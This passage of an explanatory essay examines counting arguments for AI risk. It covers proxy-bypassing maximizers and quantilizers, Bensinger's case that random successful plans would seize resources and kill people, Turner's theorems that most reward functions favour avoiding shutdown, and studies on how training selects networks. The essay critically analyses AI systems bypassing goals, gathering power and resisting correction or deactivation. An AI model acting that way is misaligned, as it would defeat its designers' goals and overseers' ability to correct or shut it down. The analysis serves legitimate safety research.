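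On the original help desk, no honest plan scores above 80, so a single bypass plan that scores 95 is enough to make the maximizer bypass the goal every day. There is no need to count the other bypass plans. The argument that most ways of scoring highly on a proxy bypass the goal is therefore weaker than it looks when applied to a maximizer. Having more bypass plans does make it more likely that one of them has the top score, but how much more likely depends on how the scores of honest and bypass plans are distributed.

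### Random plans that succeed

Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, gives a counting argument with stated weights. Bensinger imagines a plan drawn at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that someone could write in a formal language. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve a technological goal far beyond human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation. Bensinger thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

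One reason is that achieving something so difficult usually requires knowledge and abilities that are enough to do many other dangerous things. Another is that a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes potential threats. People's bodies, food and air are resources, and people could build a rival system. Bensinger argues that the danger comes from the task itself and doesn't require a system that hates people or is self-aware.

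If shorter plans get more weight, this imaginary sampler is a quantilizer with a pass/fail score, and q is the total mass of the successful plans. The indifference objection doesn't apply, because the weights define the sampler. The choice of formal language affects the odds, but only by a limited factor that depends on the length of the program needed to translate between languages.

Nobody has calculated what share of the successful mass is dangerous. Kwa's tower game shows how the share could be close to 100% if a harmful step makes every later step easier. But if programs are weighted as in random bit strings, each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a plan that seizes resources has to be short, or else much more likely to succeed to make up for its extra instructions. Bensinger's conclusion about this sampler is plausible, especially since a quantilizer over random programs performs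 about as well as an optimizer over short ones, but it depends on a judgment about what success requires rather than a completed count.

The third question is how real systems relate to these weights. Bensinger answers with a separate claim that machine learning was on track to produce systems more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of a civilization of human geniuses.

The argument depends on this claim because training can change probabilities by enormous factors. Under random typing on a 50-key keyboard, a particular 200-character reply has a probability of about one in 10³⁴⁰. If a language model gives it a probability of one in 10⁶⁰, training has made it 10²⁸⁰ times as likely. Even if harmless plans made up only one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the probability mass on successful plans under random typing, factors of this size could make them the usual result of training.

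Bensinger answers that a system doesn't have to be like a person to predict people, just as nobody has to be a cloud to model clouds. In Bensinger's view, if an imitator of human text became able to build a whole-brain emulation, most ways of imitating people that well would involve a complex and alien optimization process. A model's high probability for ordinary human replies is indeed weak evidence about plans that no human could write. But "most ways of imitating people" is also a count, and Bensinger doesn't state its weights. Bensinger gives no lower limit on the probability that training leaves for dangerous plans, and critics would need an upper limit to rule those plans out.

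### Counting goals instead of actions

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves theorems that support part of Bensinger's reasoning. Under fairly broad conditions, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open and avoid deactivation. The theorems count reward functions, not actions.

In a simple example, a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If ten different values are assigned to the ten outcomes, shutting down is best in only one tenth of the possible arrangements, those that give the shutdown outcome the highest value. Staying on is best in the other nine tenths, whatever the ten values are. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of nine, it is best in 99% of arrangements. Turner also shows that such tendencies extend beyond perfect optimization to many decision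 procedures that someone can redirect by changing a parameter.

Turner concludes that an agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours. Supporting this conclusion requires a lower limit on how often real designers end up with one of the majority of reward functions. Designers don't assign values at random, and one who correctly gives the highest value to shutting down on request always gets a function from the minority. If designers in the ten-outcome example succeed 80% of the time and otherwise arrange the values at random, the machine prefers to stay on in 18% of cases, not 90%. If their mistakes tended to favour staying on, the figure could be as high as 20%.

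For a quantilizer with a fixed proxy, the designer doesn't need to count reward functions, because it makes no difference how many other scores would have favoured the same plans.

### Counting networks by how they start

When a system's behaviour comes from training, one can count the networks that training might produce. A network's initial parameters are drawn at random from a known distribution, so every possible function has a weight, which is the probability that a randomly drawn network computes it. The count is useful if, among the functions that fit the training data, training produces each one with a probability roughly proportional to its weight.

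Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. In one experiment, they trained a small network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, stopping each run once the network made no mistakes on 10,000 training images. They then recorded how it labelled 100 new images, for which there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible labellings. A few tens of these labellings accounted for 90% of the probability. If all had been equally likely, the researchers would almost never have seen the same one twice.

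Mingard and colleagues also estimated how often random parameters that fit the training data would give each labelling, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. For the most common labellings, this estimate was typically within a factor of ten of the probability under SGD. The networks trained with SGD mislabelled 1.9% of the new images on average, compared with 1.6% for the random ones.

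These results give rough upper and lower limits for common functions, but not for rare ones. About 2.3% of the trained networks gave labellings that never appeared in a million random draws. A designer who worries about a rare bypass needs an upper limit for functions like these.

The agreement is also weaker with less training data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose parameters could take only two values, which let them estimate the distribution of networks that fit the training data perfectly. After training on handwritten digits, one type of network performed as follows on new images.

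| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% correct | 58.7% correct |
| 300 | 66.6% correct | 83.2% correct |
| 600 | 75.0% correct | 88.5% correct |

The gap narrowed with more data in most of their comparisons. This fits the closer agreement Mingard and colleagues found at 10,000 images, but the two groups used different networks and tasks. With 600 images or fewer, someone who assumed that training selects networks in proportion to their probability under the distribution of starting weights would have underestimated the trained networks' ability to generalize.

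Random parameters are extremely unlikely to produce a trained language model's behaviour. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a very small language model. They estimated a probability of one in 10 to the power of 360 million that random parameters would give a network that is near the trained one and behaves almost the same way. Training clearly makes such behaviour vastly more likely, so a behaviour's rarity among untrained networks is no evidence that training will avoid it. The comparison has to cover only networks that fit the training data.

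Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't pick individual networks exactly in proportion to their starting weights, even among those that fit the data. They find it more realistic that training picks regions of similar networks in proportion to each region's total weight. Consistent with this, they found that the regions around networks that generalize badly are smaller.

Calculating a bypass share from this would require comparing the total weight of the regions where a model bypasses the goal with that of the regions where it doesn't. A hundredfold error in that comparison could turn a share of 1% into 50%. The simplest method usually underestimates a region's weight by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose's improved method reduces this error but isn't guaranteed to remove it. A company that wants to know how often its trained model bypasses the goal will learn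 far more by drawing plans from the model and checking them.
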